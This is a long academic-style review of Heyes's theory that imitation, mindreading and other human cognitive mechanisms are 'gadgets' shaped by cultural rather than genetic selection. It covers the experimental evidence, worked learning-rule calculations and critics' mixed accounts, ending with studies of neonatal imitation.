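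Repetition is one reason unreliable lessons can have a reliable result. Suppose that each time a child hears a certain kind of story, there is a 10% chance that the child grasps that people can hold false beliefs. If the occasions are independent, the chance that the child grasps it within 30 tellings is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Having several teachers also helps, because one can make up for what another leaves out. However, this calculation covers only whether a child acquires a mechanism at all. For selection to work, children must also tend to acquire the version their teachers have, and repetition does not ensure this if learners all distort it in the same direction. Heyes acknowledges that researchers have not yet measured how robust this kind of inheritance is.

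### Choosing whom to learn from

Heyes illustrates the theory with selective social learning, the tendency to learn more from some people, or at some times, than others. Many dual-inheritance theorists regard this tendency as a genetic adaptation. She thinks rules such as "copy when uncertain" and "copy older individuals" describe two different processes. One is ordinary learning guided by attention, which humans share with other animals. The other uses explicit rules about whom to trust, which people learn from their culture.

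She gives four reasons for thinking that most social learning relies on the same associative processes as learning alone:

- Among birds and primates, the species and individuals that are good at one tend to be good at the other.
- Solitary animals can learn socially. Red-footed tortoises, for instance, live alone in the wild but learn from other tortoises in the laboratory.
- Both kinds of learning come in the same varieties, concerning single events, relations between events, and relations between actions and their results.
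- Brain imaging suggests that people use the same calculation, based on prediction error, to learn from others and from their own rewards.

A prediction error is the difference between what a learner expected and what happened. In the standard formula, named after the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, the learner corrects each estimate by a fixed fraction of the error:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

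Suppose someone thinks an adviser is right half the time, and α is 0.2. Correct advice counts as 1 and wrong advice as 0. If the next piece of advice is correct, the estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the one after that is wrong, it falls to 0.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.48. The formula isn't specific to people and would work equally well for estimating how often a weather vane is right.

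Simple attention can make such learning selective. An animal that watches large adults more than small ones will learn more from large adults, even if it has no opinion about which of them knows more. Its behaviour fits the rule "copy large adults" as a planet's orbit fits the law of gravity, but the animal doesn't represent the rule. Heyes calls such rules "planetary". She contrasts them with "cook-like" rules, which people consciously follow as a cook follows a recipe. Her examples include "copy the boat builder with the biggest fleet" and "copy digital natives". These rules are metacognitive, meaning they are about knowledge or thinking, in this case who knows what. Heyes finds evidence of them only in adults and in children older than about four or five.

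Her main experimental example is *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014), which studied 16 pairs of men. One man in each pair, the player, made 192 bets on whether blue or green would come up. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which gave one colour a 55%, 65% or 75% chance. The other man, the adviser, received a tip that was right 80% of the time and held up a blue or green card as advice. The adviser earned a bonus if the player's final score fell within ranges that only the adviser could see, so he had reason to help at some stages and mislead at others. The player knew only that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change.

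Players used both the chart and the advice. Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 mathematical models of the players' choices. In the model that best matched those choices, players tracked both how accurate the advice was and how changeable the adviser's intentions were. This model outperformed the simple formula above. The players also answered eight questions about whether the adviser was helpful, misleading or uninformative, and their answers agreed with the beliefs the model attributed to them.

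In a control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and drew cards from six decks, some accurate 80% of the time and others 20%. Heyes writes that the link between the advisers' incentives and the use of their advice disappeared when players knew that the advisers could not tell what they were recommending. Overall, players relied on the advice less but did not ignore it. On a scale from 0 (using only the chart) to 1 (using only the advice), its average weight fell from 0.39 to 0.28. Their accuracy also fell, from 73% to 64%, perhaps partly because they had to keep track of six decks instead of one man.

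The experiment only partly supports Heyes's distinction. Players treated intentional advice differently and could say what they thought of the adviser, but being able to report an opinion does not prove that a conscious rule such as "copy when the adviser means to help" produced their choices. Players also seem to have tracked how changeable the advice was in the blindfold task, where nobody's intentions mattered, so that part of their learning may be general. *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* reports that, in a later experiment with 43 volunteers, the brain processed errors about individual pieces of advice before errors about how changeable the adviser was. This is further evidence of learning at two levels, but it does not show whether either level is conscious.

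### Do the rules come from culture?

If people learn explicit rules from those around them, the rules should differ between societies. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a computer game about designing arrowheads. The participants were 76 British students, 70 Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain, 73 students in Hong Kong and 73 in Chao Zhou, a relatively traditional city in mainland China. They played three seasons of 30 hunts each and earned more money for better arrowheads. On every hunt after the first in each season, they could adjust their own design or copy one of five earlier players from their own cultural group, whose scores they could see.

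In the first season, the odds that a mainland Chinese participant would copy were 2.16 times the odds for a British participant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.38 to 3.42. For men, the estimates correspond to copying on about 26% of hunts in mainland China and 14% in Britain. In the second season, the mainland odds were 2.25 times the British odds. In the third, the best design changed three times without warning. The other three groups then copied more than before, while the mainland group copied at about the same rate, and there was no longer a clear difference.

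The Hong Kong students and the Chinese students in Britain copied about as often as the British. This makes a genetic explanation unlikely, since both groups had Chinese ancestry. Mesoudi and colleagues attribute the pattern to Western influence, but students who choose to study abroad may differ from those who stay at home. Different surroundings may also have drawn different behaviour from the same inherited mechanism, as in Tooby and Cosmides's jukebox example. A questionnaire about individualism and collectivism did not help explain who copied. For Heyes's purposes, the main limitation is that the game measured how often people copied, not whether they followed an explicit rule. In all the groups, those who copied mostly chose high scorers.

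Research in Fiji can support both interpretations. In *On the nature of cultural transmission networks*, Henrich and Broesch (2011) studied whom villagers learn from. According to the summary in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, villagers favoured people they considered successful or knowledgeable, and largely agreed about who those people were. Henrich and Broesch took this as support for the idea that natural selection gave humans biases for choosing good people to learn from. Heyes emphasises the finding that Fijians, unlike Westerners, were less likely to seek advice from people with more formal education. The two findings are compatible, because people everywhere might inherit a tendency to learn from successful individuals and then learn from their culture what counts as success.

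Heyes also cites research suggesting that people learn metacognitive rules through social interaction. On her account, explicit metacognition about other people's knowledge is therefore a gadget that helps culture evolve. Good rules help learners identify experts more accurately. Once learners can find experts reliably, it becomes worthwhile to develop ways of learning from them in detail. A learner can then acquire a skill from a few experts instead of blending the efforts of many people, and with less distortion from personal trial and error.

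The primatologist Andrew Whiten objected that if "explicit" just means "expressed in words", then animals lack explicit rules by definition. Heyes referred him to a test that needs no words. The experimenter first rewards an animal for betting on its own decisions when it is probably right, then reverses the rule and rewards bets only when it is probably wrong. An animal that can represent its own confidence should be able to learn the reversed rule. The test concerns confidence in one's own decisions, so an animal that passed might still have no rules about whom to copy.

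### Teaching as a gadget

Brandl and colleagues extended the theory from learning to teaching. They define teaching broadly, as behaviour by a knowledgeable individual that helps a novice learn while putting the teacher at some disadvantage, or at least bringing it no immediate benefit. By this definition, meerkats and some ants teach. Many psychologists use the word only for intentional instruction, which they regard as a natural ability based on mindreading, because a teacher has to recognise what the pupil does not know.

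Brandl and colleagues argue instead that children assemble the ability to teach from "old parts" that serve many other purposes. A teacher has to notice errors, follow the pupil's progress, change methods when one fails and resist the urge to take over. Mindreading helps, but it is only one component. In one set of American experiments, children aged three to six could say which of two puppets did not know a game, but were no more likely to teach that puppet than the one that already knew it. In another American study, children aged three and a half to five and a half taught an adult a board game. Their executive function scores were a better predictor of how well they taught than their mindreading scores. When British adults told a pupil whether each answer was right, activity in a brain region that signals prediction errors during ordinary learning tracked the pupil's errors.

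Teaching also varies greatly between societies. By about age five, children in industrialised countries teach mainly by explaining. In rural Vanuatu, in the South Pacific, children up to age eight taught a game mostly by giving short commands and letting the learner join in. Explanations became common only at nine. Adults there with more schooling used a wider range of teaching methods, perhaps because they had picked them up in class. Brandl and colleagues also argue that teaching practices have improved cumulatively over generations.

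Brandl and colleagues accept that variation between societies could simply mean that an inherited teaching instinct is sensitive to culture. They think their explanation becomes more plausible when the variation is combined with the evidence of general-purpose parts and cumulative improvement. But a genetic programme could still assemble the general-purpose parts. Brandl and colleagues predict that children who were never exposed to teaching would not teach at all, or would teach only in the simple ways that other animals do. Testing this would separate the two views, but researchers cannot raise children without teaching.

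### Selection between groups

Heyes proposes that the mechanisms children acquire from their culture work well because of cultural group selection, in which groups with better mechanisms did better than other groups. Her example compares two versions of the imitation mechanism, M and M′. People with M′ can imitate a wider range of whole-body movements, so they are better at learning dances, stalking prey and throwing spears. They also cooperate better, because moving together promotes cooperation. M′ is common in group Y and rare in group X.

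M′ can spread in two ways. First, Y can attract more new members, who then acquire M′ from the people around them. Suppose that X and Y each have 100 people, and that 20 in X and 80 in Y have M′, which is half of the whole population. If Y gains 50 members and they acquire M′ at the same rate as the rest of Y, 140 people out of 250 have it, or 56%. Second, Y can found more new groups than X, and these groups can inherit its way of imitating. Neither process requires people with M′ to have more children. Heyes writes that successful gadgets spread because their holders "had more students, not just more babies".

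The example works only if newcomers acquire the version common in their new group, groups stay different long enough for one to outgrow the other, and M′ helps cause its group's success rather than merely accompanying it. The previous section's model of conformity shows how neighbouring groups can keep different customs, but no one has shown that they keep different imitation mechanisms. M and M′ are hypothetical. Heyes acknowledges that her book contains little about evolutionary dynamics, and she invites modellers and anthropologists to test the idea.

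Her tentative history also needs revision. Heyes suggests that population changes about 250,000 years ago started the cultural evolution of gadgets, and that the starter kit was already in place by then. But her own evidence from skulls puts part of the increase in social tolerance within the past 200,000 years.

### The argument by elimination

In her reply to commentators, Heyes gives another argument for cultural selection, using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It has four premises:

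1. Distinctively human mechanisms do their jobs well.
2. When a trait typical of a species suits its environment, the fit comes from intelligent design, genetic selection or cultural selection.
3. Nobody designed most of these mechanisms.
4. Genetic selection was not the main source of their fit.

It follows that cultural selection must have been the main source.

The first premise needs evidence of what each mechanism is for and how well it works. Heyes says her conclusion applies only to the extent that the mechanisms are adaptive. If mindreading turned out to be fairly inaccurate, there would be less fit to explain.

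The second premise holds only if the list is complete. It leaves out individual learning, which also fits minds to their surroundings within a lifetime. A child who learns to catch a ball by trial and error has a well-adapted skill, but that skill did not come from selection among competing cultural variants. Heyes would therefore have to show that individual learning cannot explain the fit without cultural selection, which some of her critics doubt.

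The third premise is easy to accept for imitation, which nobody set out to invent, but less clear for abilities that parents and teachers deliberately improve. Heyes grants that people now design reading programmes, and many small deliberate improvements could add up over generations even if nobody planned the overall result.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which needs separate evidence for each mechanism. Heyes believes that research on imitation, mindreading and language provides this evidence. Failure to find a genetic adaptation is weak evidence that none exists unless the research would probably have detected one. Even if all four premises are true, the argument only identifies cultural selection as the remaining candidate. To observe selection directly, researchers would have to find variants of a mechanism and show that learners inherit them and that some spread because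 of what they do.

### A position between instinct and general learning

Heyes's account combines the specialised mechanisms of evolutionary psychology with the general-purpose learning that its opponents favour. Unlike many others who emphasise learning, she claims that the information comes from culture. A child inherits a way of reading minds that earlier generations developed, rather than working one out by reflecting alone or testing private theories.

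Heyes defines a cognitive gadget as a distinctively human mechanism shaped mainly by selection among cultural variants, and a cognitive instinct as one shaped mainly by selection among genetic variants. She allows that many mechanisms could lie between the two. She places imitation and mindreading near the gadget end, and associative learning and the newborn's interest in faces near the instinct end. She objects only to assuming that a mechanism belongs in the middle without measuring what culture and genes each contribute.

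Gadgets need not be universal, and Heyes now includes the specialised skills of chess players, lace makers and abacus users among them, though she is mainly interested in mechanisms that nearly everyone has. Because these depend on culture, she thinks human nature can change over centuries instead of geological ages, and that it is more fragile than most psychologists assume. A war or epidemic that interrupted social learning could destroy both knowledge and the mechanisms people use to acquire it.

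## Mixed accounts, and whether culture alone can shape a mechanism

Heyes puts imitation and mindreading near the gadget end of her scale, but several critics think most distinctively human mechanisms belong nearer the middle. They accept that children learn to imitate, talk and read minds, but suspect that genes have made these particular abilities easier to learn. Other critics accept that genes contributed little to these mechanisms but doubt that cultural selection was what shaped them.

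### Culture working on evolved dispositions

Dan Sperber, a cognitive scientist who studies how ideas spread, thinks that sorting abilities into instincts and gadgets is the wrong task. He places them on a scale of canalisation, which is the degree to which genes keep a trait's development on much the same course whatever the surroundings. The purpose of a mind is to fit behaviour to circumstances, so natural selection could fix a response that always worked but would leave more to experience where circumstances varied. Sperber therefore expects mental abilities to be scattered along the whole scale.

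He describes two ways an evolved disposition can shape a cultural skill. The skill may serve the purpose for which the disposition evolved. Cuisines, for example, differ with history and local ecology, but they all serve inherited tastes that help people find a balanced diet. Or the skill may exploit a disposition that evolved for something else. The mechanisms people use to recognise faces evolved for real faces, but portraits, masks and smileys activate them too, and painters and make-up artists have developed skills that depend on this.

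Sperber also questions Heyes's appeal to general learning. She counts researchers who model the mind with Bayesian statistics among her allies, because their rule for updating beliefs works on any subject. Sperber replies that a mechanism can use a general rule and still be specialised, because the rule needs starting assumptions, or priors, and genes could supply them. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

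where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an infant has to discover that people look at things before reaching for them, and that each glance it sees has a likelihood ratio of 3. An infant that starts with even odds reaches 27 to 1, or about 96% confidence, after three glances. An infant that starts with odds of 1 to 99 needs seven glances to reach the same confidence. Both infants learn, and they use the same rule, but one has a head start.

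Heyes's demand for evidence about each mechanism is a fair answer to Sperber. His examples are cooking, kinship, faces and reading, and he names no evolved disposition behind imitation or mindreading. Their disagreement about reading is also partly about terminology. He treats it as a mixed case because it recruits an older visual mechanism, while she calls it a gadget because selection among cultural variants did most to fit it to its job.

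### The dispute over evidence

The evolutionary psychologist Marco Del Giudice criticized Heyes more sharply in *Cognitive gadgets: A provocative but flawed manifesto* (2019). He objected that she compares two extremes and leaves out the most plausible cases, in which a mechanism works at a basic level with little experience but needs learning to become fully competent. Babies, for example, like sweet tastes and dislike bitter ones from birth, but they spend years learning what to eat, and pregnancy or a nutrient deficiency can later overturn established preferences. Aida Roige and Peter Carruthers made a similar complaint in a 2019 review of Heyes's book in *Mind & Language*. They pointed out that many of her opponents now believe in inherited mechanisms for learning about particular subjects, which are neither instincts nor gadgets in her sense.

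Del Giudice also accuses Heyes of citing evidence selectively. For example, he says she reported that a twin study of imitation found no genetic influence when it had found some, and omitted another study that also found some. He adds that twin studies could not settle the matter anyway, because heritability does not show what builds an ability. Interest in chess and aptitude for it are about 40–50% heritable, although chess is plainly a cultural invention. He concludes that by Heyes's criteria, chess would be a better candidate for an instinct than mindreading.

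Heyes concedes this point about twin studies, but the point also limits Del Giudice's first criticism. If heritability is weak evidence of where an ability came from, the studies that Heyes left out cannot show that imitation is inherited. They only remove one of her arguments that it is not.

He also accuses Heyes of applying a double standard. He says she counts findings that do not fit a rigid inborn programme as evidence for associative learning, even where nobody has shown that associative learning could produce the whole ability. This is a reasonable warning about arguments by elimination, but it has less force where researchers have changed an ability by changing what people experience, as they have with imitation.

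### How a learned ability can become partly inherited

An ability could begin as a gadget and move along the scale later through genetic assimilation, in which selection favours genes that make a trait develop with less and less of the experience it once required. Conrad Waddington demonstrated this process in fruit flies in the 1950s. He heated the pupae, which caused some adults to lack a small wing vein, and bred from those flies. After many generations, some flies lacked the vein without any heating.

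The same could happen to a learned ability. In the previous section's example, each story a child hears gives it a 10% chance of grasping that people can hold false beliefs, so the average child needs ten stories. If a genetic variant doubled that chance to 20%, the average child with the variant would need only five. If children who understand false beliefs earlier have more surviving offspring, the variant will spread, and others like it may follow. Assimilation would be complete if children understood false beliefs without hearing any stories, and partial if they still needed one or two.

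The advantage may be small, however. After 30 stories, about 96% of children without the variant understand false beliefs, compared with 99.9% of those with it. Where a culture teaches something reliably, such a variant has little effect on who learns it, so the variant can spread only if learning sooner or with less effort is valuable in itself.

Genetic accommodation is a broader process that can also increase flexibility. In the example, a variant might help children learn from unfamiliar kinds of stories without making any particular belief inborn. Jablonka, Ginsburg and Dor compare the brain to the human hand, which has a specific inherited structure that evolved as people used tools and communicated. That structure makes the hand useful for many tasks.

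They argue that early humans lived by cooperation and learned skills for about two million years, and that selection probably favoured anything that helped people learn these skills better or with less effort. On their view, language began as a cultural invention, perhaps half a million years ago, and genes then adapted to it. The larynx, the muscles around the mouth and the control of breathing all changed, and they see no reason why the brain would not have changed too. They also list features of the human brain that differ from those of other apes, including a bundle of fibres involved in producing speech.

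The changes to the vocal organs are good evidence that genes have responded to language. The brain comparisons are weaker evidence, because the extra tissue could be specialised for language or could help with learning in general. Antonella Tramacere and Fabrizio Mafessoni also defend a mixed account in *Cognitive Twists* (2024). They use "twist" to mean a mechanism that results from learning and genes evolving together.

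### Heyes's reasons for doubting assimilation

Heyes considered assimilation in her book and gave two reasons for doubting that it has happened to gadgets. First, she looked for evidence of it and found none. If genes had prepared people to acquire an ability in the conditions in which their ancestors acquired it, people should learn it faster in those conditions than in artificial ones.

Jablonka and colleagues accept that people learn familiar and unfamiliar tasks equally well, but they think this is because selection favoured flexibility. If they are right, Heyes's test can detect genes for particular gestures or beliefs, but not genes that make a whole subject easier to learn. However, their explanation would be hard to refute if every failure to find a genetic bias counted as a sign of selection for flexibility.

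Heyes's second reason is that gadgets have to track things that change too quickly for genes to track. Imitation has to keep up with new gestures, rituals and manual skills, and rules about whom to copy with changes in who knows what. Mindreading has to keep up with changes it causes itself, because people's ideas about minds affect how people think. A gene that fixed part of such a mechanism might spread while conditions were stable, but its bearers would be at a disadvantage once conditions changed.

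A simple calculation shows how stable conditions would have to be. Suppose that the odds of finding a helpful variant rather than its alternative grow by 1% in each generation. For the variant to rise from 1% of the population to 99%, its odds must increase from 1:99 to 99:1, which is a factor of 9,801. The number of generations required is

ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 924

At 25 years per generation, this is about 23,000 years. A style of gesture that lasts a century spans only four generations, and in that time the odds of a genetic variant suited to it would grow by about 4%. Heyes is therefore right that genes could not keep up with such changes.

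But the things that change fast are mostly details. Gestures and words change, but people have always had to match what they see others do with movements of their own, and every language requires speakers to distinguish sounds and sort the world into categories. Jablonka and colleagues make this point about language, and half a million years is 20,000 generations, ample time for genes to adapt to its permanent demands. Heyes herself says that genes can adapt to anything that stays useful as long as there are knowledgeable people to learn from. Her argument is strongest for imitation, because on her theory the mechanism consists largely of learned links between particular sights and movements, so there may be little else for genes to take over. It is weaker for mindreading, because people have always had beliefs and desires.

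### Are gadgets easy to change?

Heyes's second reason also assumes that gadgets can change faster than genes. Rachael Brown (2021), in *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, argues that this impression comes from thinking about tools and fashions. Brown, a philosopher of biology, compares the bow and arrow with the human forelimb and asks which of them a gadget would resemble in its evolvability, meaning its capacity for cumulative and lasting evolutionary change. Her argument has five steps:

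1. Selection can only work on variants that arise, so a trait improves quickly only if there is a good supply of useful ones.
2. When the parts of a complex trait depend on one another, most random changes are useless or harmful, and large ones are especially risky.
3. Toolmakers can get round this problem because they understand roughly how a tool works and can adjust the other parts to suit a change.
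4. Gadgets are complex too, but people have little idea how they work and cannot take them apart and rebuild them.
5. Gadgets are therefore unlikely to improve quickly, even though people inherit them through culture.

The forelimb illustrates the second step. A mutation that shortened one forearm bone would do harm unless the muscles, nerves and other bones changed to match. The parts of a bow depend on each other just as much, but a bowyer who tries a new string can alter the bow to suit it. If the string fails, the bowyer can learn that its fibre would be better for binding arrowheads. A bowyer can also make many bows in a lifetime, whereas a person may have only two or three children.

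Gadgets lack these advantages. Brown calls them "translucent", because people have some idea of what improves them but not why. Dance teachers use mirrors, for example, and on Heyes's theory mirrors strengthen the links that make imitation possible. But people generally value dancing for companionship and pleasure, so if a change in the dances made children worse at imitating, people might not notice. An adult also can't start again with a better mechanism, as a bowyer can start a new bow. Changes have to build on what is already there, and most of the important ones would have to come early in childhood.

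Brown does not think this refutes Heyes, whose evidence that people learn these mechanisms does not depend on how fast the mechanisms evolve. Heyes also agrees that deliberate design played little part in their evolution. But Brown's argument weakens the explanation of why genes have not come to encode the mechanisms. If gadgets change slowly, genetic evolution has more time to catch up, and the apparent lack of assimilation becomes harder to explain.

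The damage to Heyes's account is limited, because a gadget only has to evolve faster than genes, not as fast as a bow. One adult can influence many children, and people can adopt a successful group's whole way of life without knowing which part of it helps. Literacy has reached more than 80% of the world's people in about 6,000 years, roughly a quarter of the time in the calculation above. But literacy is a favourable case for Heyes, since scripts are visible and teachers can deliberately improve their lessons. Nobody has measured how fast imitation or mindreading has changed.

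### Mental abacuses

Some gadgets are found in only a small minority of people. These are useful examples because there is little doubt that culture built them. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* (Buskell, 2020) discusses people who calculate by imagining an abacus. In the Indian state of Gujarat, children learn the technique in a three-year after-school course. Priyanshi Somani, who won the overall title at the 2010 Mental Calculation World Cup, had to solve ten problems, each adding ten ten-digit numbers, all in under three minutes.

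They usually train on the soroban, a Japanese abacus. Each column has four lower beads worth one unit each and one upper bead worth five. A user shows 7 by moving the upper bead and two lower beads to the central bar. Only two lower beads are then left, so to add 4, the user adds one bead in the tens column and takes away six units, leaving 11. This differs from the procedure on paper. With practice the movements become automatic, and eventually students can do without the abacus.

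Buskell uses the abacus case to solve a puzzle in Heyes's account. If information is only material for mental mechanisms to process, it is unclear how it could ever build a mechanism. He answers that the arrangement of the information matters as well as its content. Years of working with the beads give students a way of calculating that mirrors the structure of the abacus.

Mental abacus users therefore show that culture can build a specialised mechanism without any genes for it. Their case also suggests an exception to Brown's argument, because anyone who redesigned the abacus would change the mechanism that students acquire. People can inspect and improve the abacus even if they know nothing about the brain. Imitation and mindreading have no obvious external model like this, and children acquire them without taking a course, so the example doesn't show how these abilities arise.

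### Starting cultural evolution

Charles Rathkopf and Daniel Dennett find an apparent circle in Heyes's account of how gadgets began. Cultural evolution needs accurate learning, which requires people to choose carefully whom to learn from. Careful choice requires metacognition, but Heyes says metacognition is itself a product of cultural evolution.

Rathkopf and Dennett think the circularity disappears if metacognition developed gradually, with a less accurate form of cultural evolution producing the first rough versions. Animals may show what those early versions were like. In one experiment, captive chimpanzees saw a person switch on a light with her forehead. They were more likely to copy her if her hands had been free than if they had been full, as though they were sensitive to whether she had a reason. Monkeys bet more on decisions they are likely to get right. Rathkopf and Dennett place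 this behaviour between Heyes's two kinds of rule, those that merely fit an animal's behaviour and those that people consciously follow.

Heyes can accept this, since she had already argued that Darwinian selection does not need perfect copying. But the intermediate forms could have evolved through genes, culture or both. Filling the gap between animals and humans therefore makes her history more plausible, but it doesn't show that culture caused the change.

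Lindsey Powell, a developmental psychologist, suggests that imitation came before cultural selection and helped start it. She agrees with Heyes that children learn to imitate, but not that selection among cultural variants shaped how they learn to do it. People like those who imitate them, and infants prefer imitators before they use imitation to learn. Parents may copy their babies, and smile when their babies copy them, simply because they enjoy each other's company. The sociable temperament in Heyes's starter kit could then produce imitation anew in every generation.

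Heyes's argument by elimination leaves out both this possibility and individual learning. If a disaster destroyed a group's traditions, Heyes would expect its children to imitate less well, whereas Powell would expect imitation to recover as long as parents still played with their babies. In Heyes's favour, practices such as synchronised dances and drills could extend imitation to whole-body movements that ordinary play does not cover, so both could be right about different parts of the ability.

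Olivier Morin, reviewing the book in *Mind & Language*, also doubted that imitation and mindreading spread through selection between groups, since literacy did not. Heyes can answer that people deliberately spread and improve reading, while nobody designed the older gadgets. This explains why the two histories might differ, but it is not evidence that groups with better mindreaders outgrew their neighbours.

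### Telling a gadget from a mixed case

Heyes and the critics who favour mixed accounts disagree about whether people learn about certain subjects more easily than general advantages in attention, motivation and learning would predict. Both sides expect children to learn the abilities in question, and expect those abilities to vary between cultures, so evidence of either cannot decide between them. Evidence that genes matter cannot decide it either, because Heyes already accepts that genes affect attention, motivation and general learning.

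An experiment could test this by giving people two tasks of equal difficulty, with the same practice and rewards. In one, they would learn to make a hand movement when they saw someone else make it. In the other, they would learn to make the same movement when they saw an abstract pattern. If imitation is a gadget, people who pay equal attention to both should learn both equally fast. If genes have prepared people to imitate, they should learn the first task faster, even with movements that are new to them.

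Researchers would have to test young infants, or control closely what the learners had already seen and done, because adults have watched their own hands for years and might learn faster as a result. An advantage that appeared before the relevant experience, and in societies that raise children differently, would be good evidence for a mixed case. Equal learning speeds would favour a gadget, but they could not rule out a small genetic contribution, since a difference too slight to measure in a laboratory might still have affected survival over hundreds of generations. Heyes's definition allows for such a contribution, because it requires only that culture mostly shaped the mechanism.

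## Imitation: inborn ability or learned associations

Heyes gives her most detailed account of how general learning could build a specialised mechanism in the case of imitation. She uses the word narrowly, to mean that seeing someone's action causes the observer to move the parts of their own body in the same way relative to one another. A boy imitates a group of men if seeing them clasp their hands behind their backs causes him to do the same, but not if he just wears similar clothes and walks along behind them.

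### The correspondence problem

The boy sees the men's arms go back and their hands disappear. When he makes the same movement, he feels a pull in his shoulders and one hand touching the other. These feelings do not resemble what he saw, yet he picks the movement that looks the same to a bystander. Psychologists call the question of how he does this the correspondence problem. It is most acute for faces and whole-body postures, because people cannot see themselves perform these, and milder for hand movements, because people can watch their own hands.

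In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old could copy gestures such as sticking out the tongue. They came to believe that humans are born with a mechanism that represents the acts they see and the acts they perform in the same format, as relations between body parts, such as the tongue being beyond the lips. This would let a baby compare what it is doing with what it saw and adjust its movements until the two match.

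Heyes objects that this theory names a device without explaining how it gets from the image of a face to a relation between body parts, or from that relation to a command to the muscles. Some researchers identify the device with mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. Heyes thinks this leaves the problem unsolved, because it doesn't explain how a cell comes to respond to both a movement and the sight of that movement.

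### Associative sequence learning

Heyes's own theory, associative sequence learning, does without a common format. It assumes that if the sight of an action and the command to perform it are often active in the brain at the same time, a link forms between them. Afterwards the sight alone can activate the command. Heyes calls such a link a matching vertical association, and she lists four kinds of experience that could produce it:

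- Babies watch their own hands. When a baby closes its fist and sees the fist close, the sight and the command occur together.
- Adults imitate babies. If a baby raises its eyebrows and its mother does the same, the baby sees eyebrows rise just as it moves its own.
- Mirrors show people their own faces and postures.
- In dances, drills and other synchronised activities, people see others make the movement that they are making themselves.

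Children could learn to imitate many hand movements by watching themselves, but not facial expressions or whole-body movements. For those they need other people or mirrors, which is why Heyes thinks culture supplies much of the ability to imitate.

A link of this kind only lets a child repeat a movement she can already make. To learn a new dance step, she must also put the movements in the right order, which Heyes explains with two general processes. Perceptual sequence learning stores the order of events a person observes. Motor sequence learning stores the order of a person's own movements, and normally operates only during practice, as when someone learns to ride a bicycle. The links connect these two processes. If the step consists of raising an arm, turning the head and stamping, the child first learns the order by watching. Each remembered sight then activates the movement linked to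 it, so she makes the movements in the same order and motor learning can store them.

Heyes compares this to understanding a new sentence made of familiar words. The comparison implies that a child who has no link for one of the movements cannot copy it in this way. Having a link doesn't make a child copy, either. The theory concerns the ability to imitate, and why children copy even pointless actions is a separate question about their motives.

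On this theory, humans are better imitators than other animals mainly because of their surroundings, such as mirrors, games and adults who imitate babies, rather than a special device in their heads. Training has changed imitation in other species too. In her reply to the primatologist Claudio Tennie, Heyes welcomes his suggestion that "ape imitation is a gadget lent to apes by humans".

### Why pairing alone is not enough

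The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which described how people learn whether to trust an adviser, can also describe how a link between sight and movement grows. Let V be the strength of the link, starting at 0. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a maximum strength of 1, each experience that pairs the sight with the movement changes V by

ΔV = 0.2 × (1 − V)

The first pairing raises V to 0.20. The second adds 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16, which gives 0.36, and the third adds 0.128, which gives 0.488. The earliest pairings add the most, so a game that a parent and baby repeat a few times could already produce a usable link.

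Pairings alone would create a mess, however. Babies move constantly and often have a face in front of them, so a baby will sometimes kick just as its mother smiles. If every coincidence strengthened a link, babies would acquire many links between sights and movements that do not match. The full rule deals with this by taking into account everything else that is present:

ΔV(sight) = 0.2 × (outcome − V(sight) − V)

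Here the outcome is 1 if the baby makes the movement and 0 if it does not, and the background is whatever is always there, such as the room. The background's link to the movement changes by the same amount whenever the sight is present, and it also changes when the sight is absent.

A baby might see a smile on ten occasions and smile on eight of them. If it smiles on only two out of ten occasions when nobody else is smiling, the strength of the link between the background and smiling will average about 0.2 in the long run, and the strength of the link between the sight and smiling about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the baby smiles on eight out of ten occasions whether or not anyone else is smiling, the background will account for all of its smiling, and the link to the sight will settle around 0. Both cases have eight pairings, but they differ in contingency, which is how much more likely the movement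 is when the sight is present than when it is absent.

In 2010, Richard Cook and colleagues tested this by training adults to make one hand movement when they saw a different one, which weakens the automatic tendency to copy. The training weakened it more when the movement they saw predicted the one they had to make than when they also had to make that movement just as often without the cue. Associative learning predicts this difference, but a simpler theory, in which brain cells become connected whenever they are active together, does not.

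### Do newborns imitate?

If babies could copy facial gestures soon after birth, before they had much relevant experience, associative sequence learning would be hard to defend. Meltzoff and Moore's 1977 paper described two experiments, the first with six infants and the second with twelve, all 12 to 21 days old. In the first, an adult stuck out his tongue, opened his mouth, pushed out his lips or moved his fingers one after another, and observers who saw only a video of the baby guessed which gesture it had been watching. In the second, the babies sucked a dummy during the demonstration so that they could not copy it until it ended, and then had two and a half minutes to respond. In both experiments the babies' behaviour tended to match the adult's.

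Other researchers had mixed results. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* notes that two earlier reviews found a reliable effect only for sticking out the tongue, and that 48% of the experiments on that gesture found no effect. Still, if newborns never imitated and journals published every result, far more than half of those experiments should have found no effect.

*Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) is the largest study of the question to follow the same babies over time. The researchers recruited 106 infants in Australia and tested them at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. At each session the babies saw 11 demonstrations for a minute each, with pauses. Nine were gestures a baby might copy (four facial, two manual and three vocal). In the other two, a spoon emerged from a tube and a box opened,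 movements somewhat like those of a face. The researchers counted how often the babies made each gesture during every demonstration, so they could compare its frequency when it was shown with its frequency during each of the ten other demonstrations, instead of the usual one or two.

In the 64 infants with enough data to follow over time, none of the nine gestures passed the test for imitation. Babies stuck out their tongues more when they saw someone do the same than during seven of the ten other demonstrations, but they did so about equally often when they saw an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. An experiment with fewer comparisons could easily have had a positive result. When Oostenbroek and colleagues used only the open mouth for comparison, as many earlier studies had done, babies seemed to imitate sticking out the tongue at one week and at nine weeks. When they used only the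 happy face, they found no effect at any age.

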